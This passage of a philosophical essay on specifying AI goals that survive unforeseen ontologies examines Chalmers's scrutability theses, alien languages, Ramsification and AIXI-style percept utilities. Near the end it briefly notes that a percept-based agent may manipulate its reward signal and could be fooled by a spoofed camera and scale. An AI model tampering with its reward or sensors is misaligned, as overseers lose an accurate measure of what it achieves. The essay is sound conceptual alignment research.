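Chalmers doesn't regard this as a proof. He can close the gap with two assumptions. The first is that whenever reasoning cannot establish a claim, reasoning can establish that it cannot. The second is that a reasoner who can establish each of infinitely many claims can also establish their conjunction. Both assumptions are reasonable only for a reasoner far more powerful than any human.

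If we grant E1, a complete description also settles any question the designers ask in their own words. Let *s* be "this lump is diamond", as a designer in 1900 would have meant it. Suppose a complete sentence *d* is compatible with *s*. By E1, some possible sentence *t* of *L* implies *d* & *s*. Since *d* is complete and compatible with *t*, it implies *t*, and therefore *s*. If *d* were also compatible with ¬*s*, it would imply ¬*s* in the same way, which is impossible.

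However, there may be no fact of the matter about whether carbon-14 counts as diamond. Chalmers allows a sentence to be indeterminate in a scenario when the complete description of that scenario implies that it is. A complete description of our universe might imply this about the sentence "carbon-14 counts as diamond". The designers would then have no verdict, even with a perfect description as input.

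### An input that nobody can write down

Designers in 1900 had no concept of a quantum field, but a suitably precise term for quantum fields was already a possible expression. The ideal language therefore already had a synonym for it, along with complete descriptions of universes made of such fields. It also has the vocabulary of whatever physicists will believe in 2500. An ontology the designers did not foresee leaves no gap in the domain, as long as some possible speaker could use its basic terms.

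The ideal language covers these cases because Chalmers stipulates that it does. His stipulation establishes that an input exists, but not that anyone can write it down. Similarly, a dictionary that by definition contains every possible word must contain the right words for our universe, but nobody can look them up in it. The designers of 1900 could have said truly that their goal had an input for every scenario. They still could not have produced the input for the actual one, or written a program to recognise it. (Chalmers thinks that a much smaller vocabulary might be enough, which would help them a great deal if it is true.)

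Another difficulty is that a complete description of a world may be infinitely long. Chalmers finds it reasonably plausible that countably many finite sentences could describe the actual world completely. Current physics seems to rely on continuous functions, and the values of such a function at a suitable countable set of points determine all its other values. But a real agent would have to work with only part of an infinite description.

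There are also too many scenarios to form a set. For any infinite number κ, it is epistemically possible that the universe contains κ independent basic entities, each of which either has or lacks some property. So whichever set of scenarios we choose, there are others outside it. A function that is a set of ordered pairs therefore cannot take every scenario as input. Chalmers prefers to use a rule instead. Set theorists do the same with the rule that takes any set *S* to the set whose only member is *S*. This rule applies to every set, although its inputs and outputs are too numerous to form a set. Designers who want a goal to cover every scenario therefore could not, even in principle, fill the gaps with an arbitrary list of pairs. They would need a rule, even if it were only a crude default. For sentences of finite length, though, Chalmers thinks a smaller space of scenarios, which does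 form a set, is probably enough.

### Features that nobody could conceive of

Even the ideal language would fail to express one kind of difference between worlds. Suppose that two possible worlds are alike except that one has a feature φ₁ where the other has φ₂, and that no possible neutral concept picks out either feature. Chalmers points out that any neutral sentence true of one world may then be true of the other, so that the two have the same canonical specification. A goal function that takes specifications as input must then give the same output for both worlds.

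Earth and Twin Earth also shared a description in the vocabulary of 1750, but chemists later developed a better one. No better vocabulary is possible here, because *L* already contains every possible neutral expression. Quantum fields are a different case, because they were conceivable in 1900, though unforeseen.

The designers may have no reason to mind. Suppose the hard, clear stuff in the ground owes its hardness to φ₁ in one world and to φ₂ in the other. The function can return "whatever that stuff is" in both worlds, and an agent would count the same amount of diamond in each. This would be a problem only if the φ₁ stuff should count and the φ₂ stuff should not, and no designer could have a reason for that preference without a concept of the difference. Someone who believes that a difference can matter even if no possible mind could conceive of it won't find this reassuring.

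Chalmers notes that the example assumes, controversially, that worlds can have features of this kind. The problem changes form if he builds scenarios out of sentences. No sentence distinguishes the two worlds, so they correspond to a single scenario, and the function has only one input.

### Is some of reality beyond human language?

The ideal language contains every possible expression of a certain kind, but humans may not be able to use them all. Matti Eklund's book *Alien Structure* (2024) begins with an explorer back from a distant planet. Its inhabitants have successful science and advanced technology, but their language has no nouns, verbs or adjectives, and nothing in it works like a name, a predicate or a quantifier. In *Three Kinds of Alienness* (Eklund 2024), the inhabitants who learned our language found it incredible that reality could contain objects with properties, as our sentences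 seem to require.

Eklund calls a language *alien* if it has kinds of expression, or ways of combining them, that no familiar language has. Predicate logic is alien relative to propositional logic, which cannot represent the internal structure of a simple sentence. A word for an undiscovered disease would not by itself make a language alien. Eklund thinks alien languages are possible and that reality may have *alien structure*, which only an alien language could properly present.

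Eklund's main argument is to ask why there shouldn't be kinds of language beyond the familiar ones. *Alien Structure*, Mahant's (2025) review of his book, reports his remark that it would be a miracle if the languages we find familiar happened to include every possible kind. That seems right as far as it goes, but it is hard to support with examples. A language in which "Socrates Plato" is a complete sentence looks strange until someone explains that the sentence means that Socrates stands in a certain relation to Plato, and then it looks like English in disguise. If the explanation used alien words instead, we would have to wonder whether those words meant anything. Eklund accepts that this makes his view hard to establish by example, but he doesn't think it refutes the view.

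If he is right, the ideal language needs alien expressions and alien ways of combining them. Chalmers stipulates only that it has every simple invariant expression, but one could extend the stipulation so that the function has an input even for a universe with alien structure. The function's value for that input is less certain, because a goal that counts carbon atoms presupposes that there are objects to count. Eklund mentions several ways in which alien and familiar descriptions might be related. They might be incompatible, so that at most one is true. A universe with alien structure might then contain no objects, and the function would return zero diamonds. Reality might instead contain both kinds of structure, or have no structure of the relevant kind and be equally open to either description. In either of these cases, the designers could count diamonds as usual.

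In *How to Speak an Alien Language*, Richardson (2026) argues that human languages can represent anything that any language can represent. Suppose angels speak an alien language with the word "flurg". We can introduce a word *F* and stipulate that it refers to whatever the angels refer to by "flurg", if anything. Richardson calls this piggybacking, and people do it all the time with the names of strangers they have only heard about.

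Eklund replies to the simple version of this strategy that even if *F* refers to the same thing as "flurg", it does not represent that thing in the way the angels do. "There are no dinosaurs" and "the number of dinosaurs is zero" are plausibly true because of the same facts, but the second may misleadingly suggest that numbers are objects. Richardson responds by also stipulating that *F* has a logical form that preserves whatever makes the form of "flurg" a good guide to reality. He admits this is ambitious and may be impossible in practice, but he sees nothing that makes it impossible in principle. This is the weakest part of his argument, since it's fair to ask what in our use of *F* would make the stipulation succeed.

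According to Richardson, we might lack a kind of understanding. We could know what an angel's sentence means because we had stipulated a translation. But when an English speaker hears "the cat is on the mat", she simply entertains the thought that the cat is on the mat. Doing the same with an alien sentence might take mental resources that humans lack or don't use for language. He also allows that some things may be beyond human thought altogether, since it is unclear whether people can borrow a thought as they can borrow a word.

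On this view, any context that some language can describe has a description in a human language too, but that description may be useless to a designer. Someone who knows only that *F* refers to whatever the angels call "flurg" cannot tell whether flurg is diamond. Designers in 1900 had no speakers of such a language to consult, so the best they could have written was "whatever later physicists will mean by their basic terms", which is a placeholder for an input.

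Hofweber (2017), in *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?*, sets out the case for a stricter limit, on which there may be facts that humans could not represent even with unlimited time and memory. This excludes facts that are only too numerous to state, such as the distances between every two of the roughly 10²⁴ grains of sand on Earth, since each distance is easy to state. An ineffable fact might be to us what the economic crisis in Greece is to a honeybee, which can represent where the nectar is but could not represent the crisis however much time it had. We can imagine beings who stand to us as we stand to the bee. Human minds also evolved to deal with stable, medium-sized objects, and it would be surprising if they were equipped to represent everything else.

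Hofweber also argues that there are more facts than sentences in human languages. These languages have finitely many words and finite sentences, so they contain only countably many sentences, while there are uncountably many facts (for example, the fact, for each real number, that it is a real number). Chalmers's ideal language can avoid this limit because its sentences can be infinitely long. Hofweber is most interested in a structural limit. If we only lacked a name for some object, more capable beings could lend us theirs, a method that Richardson extends. But they could not communicate a fact to us if our minds lacked the kind of structure it required.

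Hofweber suggests that we never seem to run into such facts because what we can represent may be like the integers. If you add, subtract or multiply integers, you get another integer. Someone who could talk only about integers and these operations could state the answer to every question they could ask, and would have no hint of the fractions in between. If they could divide, they would soon find some. In the same way, whenever we can represent an event, we can perhaps represent its cause, and whenever we can represent a fact, its explanation. We would then never reach the rest of reality by asking ordinary questions. According to Hofweber (2017), in *Ineffable Facts, Deep Ignorance, and the Sub-Algebra Hypothesis, Part 2*, what we could not represent would be irrelevant even to regular science, though not to the question of what reality as a whole is like.

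A goal about diamonds is fairly safe from this problem, since what diamonds are made of is an ordinary scientific question. Goals about everything that exists are at more risk. A function that adds up all the value in the universe might give a total that seems complete to any human but leaves out most of reality. An artificial agent might also be able to represent things that humans cannot, so its designers could not understand some of its inputs even with its help.

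However, these arguments depend on an assumption that Hofweber thinks we have good but not conclusive reason to reject. If it is false, it naturally follows that nothing is beyond us. He later defended a position of this kind at length in *Idealism and the Harmony of Thought and Reality*, where he maintains that human minds constrain the totality of facts but do not construct it, and that things exist independently of us. Eklund (2025), in a review, describes the case for this as primarily linguistic. If Hofweber is right, a human with unlimited time and memory could in principle state any fact about any context, but the designers of 1900 would still not have known which facts to state.

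### Machines with alien contents

An artificial agent may describe the world to itself in terms that its designers do not share. Cappelen and Dever's (2024) *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* gives the example of a community where people are dying younger and nobody knows why. Researchers give an AI system medical records, weather data, crime reports and traffic logs, and it finds a crucial factor in some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent high-pressure system. The factor might be an unnoticed disease, but it might also fit none of our categories. In another example, a map-making system keeps redesigning its methods until no human can recognise the results as maps. Even if a system writes fluent English, it may not mean what we mean by the same words. Cappelen and Dever suggest that GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, might have been using our words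 to express contents of its own, if it meant anything at all.

Eklund, in *AI and Alien Languages*, distinguishes between these examples. A word for an odd category of patients, birds and weather would still be an ordinary predicate, even if humans could never learn it. It would be like Nelson Goodman's "grue", which applies to things observed before a certain date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. A system that used no predicates, or whose representations were neither true nor false, would differ more from us. Eklund thinks this could happen if an AI system developed its own language. On a view associated with Noam Chomsky, human languages get their structure from innate, language-specific features of human minds. Deep learning systems rely on general learning mechanisms instead, so we have no reason to assume that a language they developed would share that structure.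 Eklund describes some of his suggestions about AI as speculation.

The ideal language has what the designers need for the grue-like cases if the system's terms are invariant or have invariant counterparts. This is less clear for systems whose representations are neither true nor false, because Chalmers defines scenarios by asking which sentences could be true together, and that question does not apply to such representations. In either case, the agent has a description of its context and can use it, but the designers can't read that description, so they can't say what their goal function should return for it. This is a severe form of Arbital's problem of unknown representation, since there may be no human concept for the designers to find in the agent's model.

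Cappelen and Dever consider two ways for designers to handle a system's alien concept. The designers could look for a human concept that is similar to it, overlaps with it, or plays a similar role, or they could adopt the alien concept itself. They might define "gloobish" as "having the feature that the system picks out when its red light flashes", but this would tell them little more than that the light had flashed. For "gloobish" to mean what the system means, the designers would have to defer to the system in whatever way passes meaning from one speaker to another, and nobody knows whether people can defer to machines in this way.

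The same difficulty arises when humans give instructions to machines. Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being, but we cannot give that instruction in our own terms to a machine that has no concept of injury. Cappelen and Dever suggest looking for a concept the machine does have whose content depends on facts about human flourishing. For the diamond goal, the designers would similarly look for a concept whose content depends on the agent's dealings with diamonds. To do that, they would need to know what gives the agent's concepts their content, as well as how to find diamonds.

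## Working out the target from a limited base of truths

Nobody can write in a language that contains every possible word. Designers would do much better with a scrutability base, a limited class of truths from which an ideal reasoner could work out all the others, including what diamond is. Chalmers (2012) argues in *Constructing the World* that such a class exists. He calls a truth *scrutable* from the base if the reasoner could work it out from there.

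### Three scrutability theses

In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew all the forces of nature and the position of everything at one moment, and could calculate the whole past and future from them. Chalmers gives the reasoner more information than Laplace did. If quantum mechanics is indeterministic, the present does not fix the future, so the base may have to include the distribution of matter at all times. He then distinguishes three theses, each about some limited or *compact* class of truths:

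- **Inferential scrutability:** an ideal reasoner who knew the truths in the class would be in a position to know every other truth.
- **Conditional scrutability:** for every truth *p*, an ideal reasoner would be in a position to know that if the truths in the class obtain, then *p*.
- **A priori scrutability:** the reasoner could know that conditional *a priori*, which means with justification that does not depend on experience.

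The inferential version leads to paradoxes because the reasoner has to be in the world it reasons about. Our world presumably contains no such reasoner, and this is a truth that no such reasoner could know. In the conditional version, the reasoner can be outside our world and consider it as a hypothesis. The a priori version adds that the reasoner needs no other evidence, so the base has to contain all the relevant empirical information. A goal function needs something like this third version, because an agent considering a universe of quarks has to get its target from the description of that universe.

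To be compact, a class of truths must use only a few families of expressions, such as logical terms or words for conscious experiences. Chalmers would like fewer than ten families, would accept twenty, and thinks more than a hundred would stretch the term. He also rules out tricks. For example, one could perhaps encode every truth of English in a single real number. Every truth would then be scrutable from a statement of that number, but only because the number already contained the answers.

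### The base PQTI

Chalmers's main candidate for a base is *PQTI*, which has four parts:

- *P* contains the truths of fundamental physics, together with truths about the size, shape, motion and other physical properties of larger objects.
- *Q* contains truths about what it is like to have various conscious experiences. Chalmers includes it because he thinks no amount of reasoning about particles would tell someone what it is like to see red.
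- *T* is a single "that's all" sentence, to the effect that the world contains nothing beyond what the rest of the base requires. Without it, a reasoner could not conclude that there are no ghosts.
- *I* contains indexical truths that tell the reasoner who and when he is, since a complete history of the universe does not reveal that it is now March.

To make the base easier to think about, Chalmers imagines a *Cosmoscope*, which Donaldson (2014), reviewing the book, compares to a science-fiction version of Google Maps. It stores everything in PQTI, zooms in on any place and time, reproduces any experience, simulates what would have happened if things had gone differently, and marks the user's own position. With a Cosmoscope, a reasonably intelligent person could find out who Jack the Ripper was, or look inside a gemstone and trace its history back to the rock it came from. Since the device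 only presents what is already in PQTI, Chalmers infers that an ideal reasoner could learn the same things from PQTI directly.

This argument covers what Chalmers calls ordinary truths. He treats moral, mathematical and other difficult truths one kind at a time. In the slides for *Concepts and the Scrutability of Truth*, he lists three possible responses when PQTI doesn't seem to settle a truth: conclude that there is no determinate truth there after all, assume a more powerful reasoner, or add to the base. A designer with a goal about justice might need to add to the base, but a goal about diamonds probably doesn't require any moral terms.

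### From the actual world to every scenario

PQTI is supposed to be a base for the truths about our world. Donaldson points out that even if our world has a compact description, one compact vocabulary may not be able to describe every possible world. Suppose there were a thousand kinds of possible world, and each needed eight families of expressions that were useless for describing the others. Every world would have a compact base, but a vocabulary that covered all of them would need 8,000 families.

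Designers who do not know which world they are in need the single vocabulary, and so does an agent that has to compare several hypotheses about its world. The thesis they need is *Generalized Scrutability*, which Chalmers defines in his *Glossary (for Constructing the World)*. With *C* for a class of sentences, it comes to this:

> Some compact class *C* is such that, for every epistemically possible sentence *S*, *C* has an epistemically possible subclass *C*′ from which *S* is scrutable.

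Each *C*′ is a consistent selection from *C*. *C* itself is not epistemically possible, because it has to contain both "there are nuclei" and "there are no nuclei". By the same argument that applied to the ideal language, a *C*′ that settles every question in the vocabulary of *C* also settles whether a given lump is diamond, unless it implies that there is no fact of the matter.

The case for Generalized Scrutability begins with examples such as Oscar's verdict about a world with XYZ in the lakes. Chalmers adds that if people can reach the right verdict about the actual world, and not by accident, they must also be able to reach verdicts about many other scenarios. That seems right, but the thesis covers all scenarios, and the ones at issue here are the least like any that people have practised on.

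Compactness also gives designers only limited help, because Chalmers counts all the expressions of microphysics as one family. A compact class can therefore contain an unlimited number of physical terms, including terms from theories that nobody has thought of.

### Reaching a verdict

Suppose a designer in 1900 receives a complete description *D* of a universe. *D* does not contain the word "diamond" or any close relative of it, because otherwise it could simply state the answer. She can proceed as follows:

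1. She sets aside her own beliefs about what gemstones consist of and supposes that *D* is true.
2. She works out from *D* how the things around her look and behave, what they are made of and where they came from.
3. She finds the clear stones that people dig up, cut and set in rings while making the sound "diamond". (*D* can describe the sound, which is a physical event, without using the word.)
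4. She sees that nearly all these stones share a structure *X*, in which each unit of a certain kind is bonded to four others.
5. She checks for anything that ought to make her hesitate, such as a second structure that half of the stones have.
6. She finds nothing of the kind and concludes, still supposing *D*, that diamond is *X*.
7. She drops the supposition and keeps the conditional "If *D*, then diamond is *X*."

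The conditional is one row of the goal function, with *D* as the input and *X* as the output. If she repeats the procedure with a description *D*′ of a different universe, she gets another row.

She never had to define diamond in the vocabulary of *D*. Chalmers supports this point with an example from Edmund Gettier. Smith has good evidence that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. But Jones has just sold the Ford, and Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is true and justified, yet nearly everyone agrees that it isn't knowledge. They can tell this without a definition of knowledge, from a description that doesn't use the word "know". Philosophers have proposed definitions with as many as fourteen clauses, and others have found counterexamples to them. Each counterexample is a judgment about a case, so these judgments cannot depend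 on the definitions.

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued that any definition of an empirical term is open to correction, because we cannot foresee every situation to which it might apply. If a goal had a value only where its designers had supplied a correct definition, his argument would leave it undefined in most cases involving an unforeseen ontology. On Chalmers's view, the designers can judge cases when they have enough information about them, and this ability can extend further than any formula they could write. But while a programmer can copy a formula into a machine, nobody knows how to do the same with an ability that no formula captures.

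### The language of a completed physics

So far the designer has received *D* from someone else. Whether she could have written it herself depends largely on *P*, since she has the words for most of the rest. The microphysical part of *P* consists of fundamental truths, in Chalmers's words, "in the language of a completed physics", and nobody has that language yet. A designer in 1900 who wrote "let the input be *P*" would have been referring to a description that nobody had written.

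She did have the vocabulary to write some of *P*, which includes truths about large objects in the language of classical physics. Those truths would be enough to distinguish a diamond from a puddle. But she could not learn from them what diamonds ultimately consist of, which is what the unforeseen ontology concerns.

There may be a way round this, because Chalmers suspects that *P* itself is scrutable from something simpler. The method he has in mind is *Ramsification*, after the philosopher Frank Ramsey. It replaces the unfamiliar terms of a theory with variables, and describes the properties they stood for by the roles they play. Let *T*(*t*₁, …, *t*ₙ) be a theory with *n* new terms, the rest of its vocabulary being old. Its *Ramsey sentence* is

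∃*x*₁ … ∃*x*ₙ *T*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ)

or in words, "there are *n* properties that are related to each other, and to the things we already have words for, in the way the theory specifies".

To see how this might help, suppose that the universe turns out to be a continuous medium, small regions of which can have two properties that future physicists call *glint* and *murk*. According to their theory:

- Regions with glint push each other apart, and regions with murk pull them together.
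- Six glint regions held together by murk form a stable cluster, which can link to at most four other clusters.
- The clear stones that scratch every other natural mineral are lattices in which each cluster links to exactly four others.

Our designer has never heard of glint or murk, but she understands every word of the Ramsey sentence: "There are two properties *x* and *y* such that regions with *x* push each other apart, regions with *y* pull them together, six *x* regions held together by *y* form a stable cluster …". If she also learns which of the structures it describes are the stones people have been cutting and selling, she can conclude that in this universe diamond is a lattice of such clusters, each linked to four others.

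The designers only needed to fix the old vocabulary, not foresee this physics, because whoever discovers the new theory can replace terms with variables. The procedure is mechanical, and an artificial agent could carry it out on its own theory. This seems to me the most promising answer so far to the complaint that an input exists but nobody can write it down.

### How much of the old vocabulary must remain

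Ramsification works only if the new theory also contains old terms. In the example, "region", "push", "stone" and "scratch" connect glint and murk to things the designer knows about. (A full treatment would replace "stone" with a variable too, since it is hardly a basic term.) But an agent's theory might be written entirely in its own symbols, and replacing all of them with variables would leave a sentence of pure logic.

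The mathematician Max Newman showed in 1928 why such a sentence is nearly empty. Suppose it says that there are four objects and a relation that links them in a ring. Any four objects satisfy it, whether they are diamonds or potatoes, because we can number them and take the relation that holds only from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, from 3 to 4 and from 4 to 1. If any set of pairs counts as a relation, we can learn only how many things there are from a consistent sentence of this kind. A goal function that took it as input would have to return the same target for two universes of the same size, even if only one of them had any diamonds.

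One response is to let the variables range only over natural properties and relations, which excludes gerrymandered ones like the ring of potatoes. The slides *From the Aufbau* object that this brings a basic concept of naturalness back into the vocabulary, and that it is unclear why we may have this concept but not others. The other response is to keep some ordinary basic terms. Chalmers's candidates include terms for causes and experiences, and perhaps terms for space and time.

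Space and time are a worry because an unforeseen physics might not have them at the fundamental level. Chalmers describes a view called *spatiotemporal functionalism*, on which "distance", for example, picks out whatever plays a certain role in physics or in our experience. If that view is correct, a designer can replace spatial words with variables too, and her description can still apply to a world that is not fundamentally spatial. She then has to connect everything to her old concepts through causes and experiences alone. If a universe also had nothing that matched our concept of a cause, it is hard to see what she could use.

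### Ramseyan humility

David Lewis argued that we can never learn from physics which property plays a given role. If a property α plays the glint role in one universe and a different property β plays the same role in another, the two universes have the same Ramsey sentence, and their inhabitants could not find out by experiment which one they lived in. Lewis called this conclusion *Ramseyan humility*. Philosophers call the properties themselves *quiddities* and disagree about whether quiddities can vary while the roles stay the same.

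This usually makes no difference to the diamond goal, for the same reason as with features that nobody could conceive of. The function can return "lattices of clusters of whatever plays the *x* role" in both universes, and an agent that followed the instruction would make clear, hard stones out of α in one and β in the other.

The difference between α and β could matter in a universe that contained both. Suppose that α plays the glint role around here, that β plays it in a distant galaxy, and that the designers introduced "diamond" by pointing at a local stone and saying "anything made of the same stuff as this". The distant stones are diamonds if being the same stuff requires only the same structure and behaviour, but not if it requires the same underlying property. A designer doesn't need a concept of α to point at something that has it, so the second reading is at least coherent. But on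 that reading, an agent could travel to the distant galaxy, run every possible test on the stones, and still not know whether they were diamonds. It could not even tell from its Ramsey sentence that the question arose. I doubt that many designers would want the second reading, and they can avoid it by saying that only the role matters.

Some people think that quiddities affect consciousness, so a designer with a goal about suffering might care about them a great deal. With PQTI as the base, that designer is better placed than one might expect, because *Q* specifies what everyone experiences, whichever properties are responsible.

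### Does the verdict need background knowledge?

The designer in our example was supposed to reach her verdict from *D* alone. Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker doubted that anyone can do this. *The Frontloading Argument* (Heck 2018) reports their objection that we may be able to know that if PQTI is true, then water is H₂O, but only because we already know from experience that the world is simple.

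Chalmers's reply is the *frontloading argument*. Let *M* be the verdict, and let *E* be whatever empirical knowledge we rely on to get from PQTI to *M*. We can suspend judgment about *E*, suppose that it is true, and reach *M* under that supposition. We can then conclude that if PQTI and *E* are both true, so is *M*, which moves *E* from our background knowledge into the conditional. Our knowledge of this conditional doesn't depend on *E*, since we only supposed it. If PQTI implies *E*, we can delete *E*, leaving the conditional that if PQTI is true, so is *M*.

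Donaldson finds this powerful but mentions two possible replies. Some ways of gaining knowledge may not be legitimate under a mere supposition, and it may be impossible to suspend judgment about all of one's evidence at once.

Heck grants the first half of the argument and objects to the deletion. Suppose that *M* is "diamond is a lattice of six-proton nuclei", and that *E* turns out to be "most of the clear stones in that jeweller's window are diamonds". *E* contains the word "diamond", so adding it to the base would defeat the purpose. Chalmers needs to show that we can do without it. He appeals to *core evidence*, which consists of what we can learn by introspection about our own experiences and by perception about the colours, shapes and similar qualities of things around us. He holds that anything knowable is knowable on the basis of core evidence. With *C* for the relevant core evidence,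 Heck sets out one version of the argument like this:

1. If PQTI and *E*, then *M*.
2. If *C*, then *E*.
3. If PQTI, then *C*.
4. Therefore, if PQTI, then *M*.

The argument is valid, but its conclusion is a priori only if all three premises are, and the second is the doubtful one. Someone may be able to tell from the look of the stones that they are diamonds, but only with further background knowledge, such as that jewellers are usually honest. Chalmers could insist that core evidence is enough without any background knowledge. Heck answers that nobody who doubted a priori scrutability would accept this, and that anyone who did accept it could derive a priori scrutability from it without the frontloading step.

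I find this criticism of the argument convincing. Heck is also sceptical of the conclusion but doesn't claim to have refuted it, and we can still check whether individual verdicts need truths from outside the base. In the simplicity case they may not, since a complete description of a universe already contains the information about how simple it is.

Frontloading has a further limitation for unforeseen ontologies. Suppose the designer's background knowledge in 1900 included the mistaken belief that atoms are indivisible, and *D* describes atoms with nuclei. *D* and *E* then contradict each other. The kind of conditional Chalmers uses is true whenever its first part is contradictory, so "if *D* and *E*, then diamond is *X*" is true for every *X*, including granite, and the designer can learn nothing from it. She has to give up *E*, so *D* must be sufficient for her verdict by itself.

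### Could she change her mind?

W. V. Quine argued in 1951 that no statement is immune to revision, and that we can keep any statement if we make big enough changes elsewhere in our beliefs. If he was right, the designer's conditionals are as open to revision as anything else. She might say today that if *D*, then diamond is *X*, and tomorrow that if *D*, then diamond is *Y*. We would then want to know whether *X* or *Y* is the value of her goal function.

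The standard answer, from Paul Grice and Peter Strawson, is that some revisions change the meaning of the words. If people started using "bachelor" for sociable men, they could come to reject "all bachelors are unmarried", but this would not show that the original claim was ever in doubt. Quine can ask for a principled way to tell a change of meaning from a change of opinion. Chalmers tries to provide one in *Revisability and Conceptual Change in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism"* (2011) and in a handout, *Constructing the World, Chapter 7*. He compares what someone says after getting the evidence with what she would have said about that evidence beforehand.

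In an example from Hilary Putnam, we discover that the furry things in our houses are robots controlled from Mars, and we reject the sentence "all cats are animals". But if someone had described this discovery to us in advance, we would have agreed that in that case cats are not animals. The new judgment was implicit in our old dispositions, so we have no reason to think that the meaning of "cat" has changed.

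Chalmers also states the test in terms of probability. Let *p*₁(*S* | *E*) be someone's earlier degree of belief in *S* on the supposition that *E*, and let *p*₂(*S*) be her degree of belief after learning *E* and nothing else relevant. If she is rational and means the same by *S* throughout, then

*p*₂(*S*) = *p*₁(*S* | *E*)

Suppose our designer is 90% confident that if the glint theory is true, diamond is the lattice in which each cluster has four links. She then learns that the theory is true and says she is only 20% confident that this lattice is diamond. Either she has been irrational or she no longer means the same thing by "diamond". An agent that is supposed to pursue her original goal should use her earlier 90% estimate.

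Chalmers adds that a conditional about a complete scenario is especially secure. People usually revise a belief because of new evidence, but if *D* already includes all the evidence there could be, no new evidence can prompt a revision.

This is a good answer to Quine if the earlier degree of belief exists. The handout lists the objection that people do not always have such conditional beliefs, and the designers of 1900 surely had none about quantum fields. Ramsification helps a little, since they could have had opinions about a theory stated in their own words. The equation also constrains how opinions change but not where they start. A second designer could start at 10% where the first starts at 90%, and both could always obey the rule. To get a single value for the goal, we have to assume that ideal reasoning would bring them to the same verdict, which is roughly what scrutability was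 supposed to establish.

### The right way to answer "what is diamond?"

Laura Schroeter objects on different grounds. She argues that the stronger scrutability theses are plausible only if we accept a controversial account of how we should answer questions of the form "what is *x*?", and that philosophers who think reference depends on the environment have good reason to reject that account.

The worry applies to steps 4 to 6 of the designer's procedure, where she treats her present ways of recognising diamonds as the standard and looks for whatever meets it in *D*. When chemists asked what diamond was, they were trying to understand something that people had talked about for centuries, rather than simply applying a standard they already had. What they learned sometimes gave them reason to change their view of which features mattered. If inquiry works like this, the right answer may depend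 on how a community's investigation actually goes, and the designer's armchair judgement may have no special authority.

In *Concepts and the Scrutability of Truth*, Chalmers replies generally to objections that appeal to missing information. If a verdict needs some empirical knowledge, he writes, we should put it in the base. The history of a community's inquiries is part of the history of the world, so *D* already includes it. An ideal reasoner could read about the chemists, see why they changed their minds, and decide whether they were right to.

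This answers the objection if the chemists' history is only evidence about what diamond is. It is less successful if their decisions partly determine what counts as diamond and more than one decision would have been reasonable. Suppose *D* describes a universe where nobody ever asks about carbon-14. The reasoner can see that no one has settled the matter but cannot settle it on their behalf, so this input gets no verdict.

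### Nobody is an ideal reasoner

These theses all describe what an ideal reasoner could work out. People make mistakes even with 68 + 57, so Chalmers asks what they are in a position to judge after enough rational reflection, rather than what they actually say. The value of the goal function at *D* is then the verdict the designer *ought* to reach. This deals with error, but only by relying on facts about what she ought to conclude, and Chalmers does not try to reduce those facts to anything about her behaviour.

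Heck agrees with Jason Stanley that an idealisation this extreme may tell us very little about the thoughts of actual people. The reasoner has to understand a possibly infinite description of an entire universe and draw every conclusion that follows from it. It isn't obvious that such a reasoner would still have our concept of diamond.

I think this matters less than it might seem for whether a value exists. The 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π has a definite value although nobody has calculated it, and a verdict about *D* could be definite in the same way. But nobody has proved that every ideal reasoner with the designer's concepts would reach the same verdict about diamond, whereas we do have a proof that every digit of π is determined.

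A designer can write down only an approximate definition. Chalmers suggests that even if no finite definition of a word gets every case right, there may be an endless series of longer and longer definitions in which, for any given universe, all the definitions after some point give the correct answer. A designer could program an agent with the thousandth definition, or the millionth. But that point may differ between universes, and neither the designer nor the agent has any general way to tell whether they have reached it for the universe they are in.

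## Percepts and computations as inputs every world model shares

A definition of diamond can fail in an unfamiliar universe because it mentions atoms or stones, and the agent's new model may contain neither. Designers could try to avoid this by stating the goal only in terms that remain in any ontology. One candidate is the agent's percepts, the data from its sensors. Another is the outputs of computations, since 7 × 9 is 63 whatever the world is made of.

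### Goals about percepts

AIXI, the idealised agent that considers every computable hypothesis, has a goal of this kind. Marcus Hutter designed it to interact with its environment in cycles. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) describes the standard version, in which the agent takes an action in each cycle and receives a percept, made up of an observation (such as a camera image) and a reward between 0 and 1. The record of its actions and percepts is its *history*. AIXI chooses the actions with the highest expected future reward, averaged over all its hypotheses. A hypothesis whose shortest program is *K* bits long starts with a weight proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, so a hypothesis ten bits shorter than another starts with 1,024 times the weight.

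Adding up rewards is only one way to score a history. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) gives the general form as a utility function *u*: *H* → [0, 1], where *H* is the set of all finite histories. If *w*(*ν*) is the weight of a model *ν*, and *ν*(*h* | *π*) is the probability that *ν* gives to a complete history *h* when the agent follows the policy *π*, the expected utility of the policy is

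Σ_*ν* *w*(*ν*) Σ_*h* *ν*(*h* | *π*) *u*(*h*)

The models supply only the probabilities. The number *u*(*h*) is the same whichever model is true, so nobody has to translate the goal when the agent discovers nuclei. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) defines an environment as a probability distribution over percept sequences, given the agent's actions, so every model must supply the probabilities. A theory of quantum fields that made no predictions about the camera would not yet be a model in this sense. A percept goal is therefore defined in every model the agent can consider, provided that the agent's sensors stay the same.

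Even so, a goal can have a value for every history and still have no best way to pursue it. In an example from *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an agent gets a reward only the first time it takes a certain action, and the reward at time *t* is 1 − 1/*t*. Acting at time 10 earns 0.9 and acting at time 100 earns 0.99. Waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. The paper rules out such cases by requiring the utility function to be continuous.

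### The same percepts with and without diamonds

De Blanc agrees that percept goals, such as AIXI's, avoid ontological crises. He rejects them because designers care about what happens in the environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy for that. The signal also comes from a system that the agent may try to manipulate.

Suppose an agent watches a vault through a camera and reads the weight of its contents from a scale. In world A, the vault holds 100 kg of diamonds. In world B, it holds no diamonds, but someone has put 100 kg of lead on the scale and a screen in front of the camera that shows exactly what the camera would see in world A. Whatever the agent does, it receives the same percepts in both worlds and so has the same history. Any function of that history therefore returns the same number in both worlds. If the number is an estimate of the diamonds in kilograms, it is wrong by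 at least 50 in one of the worlds.

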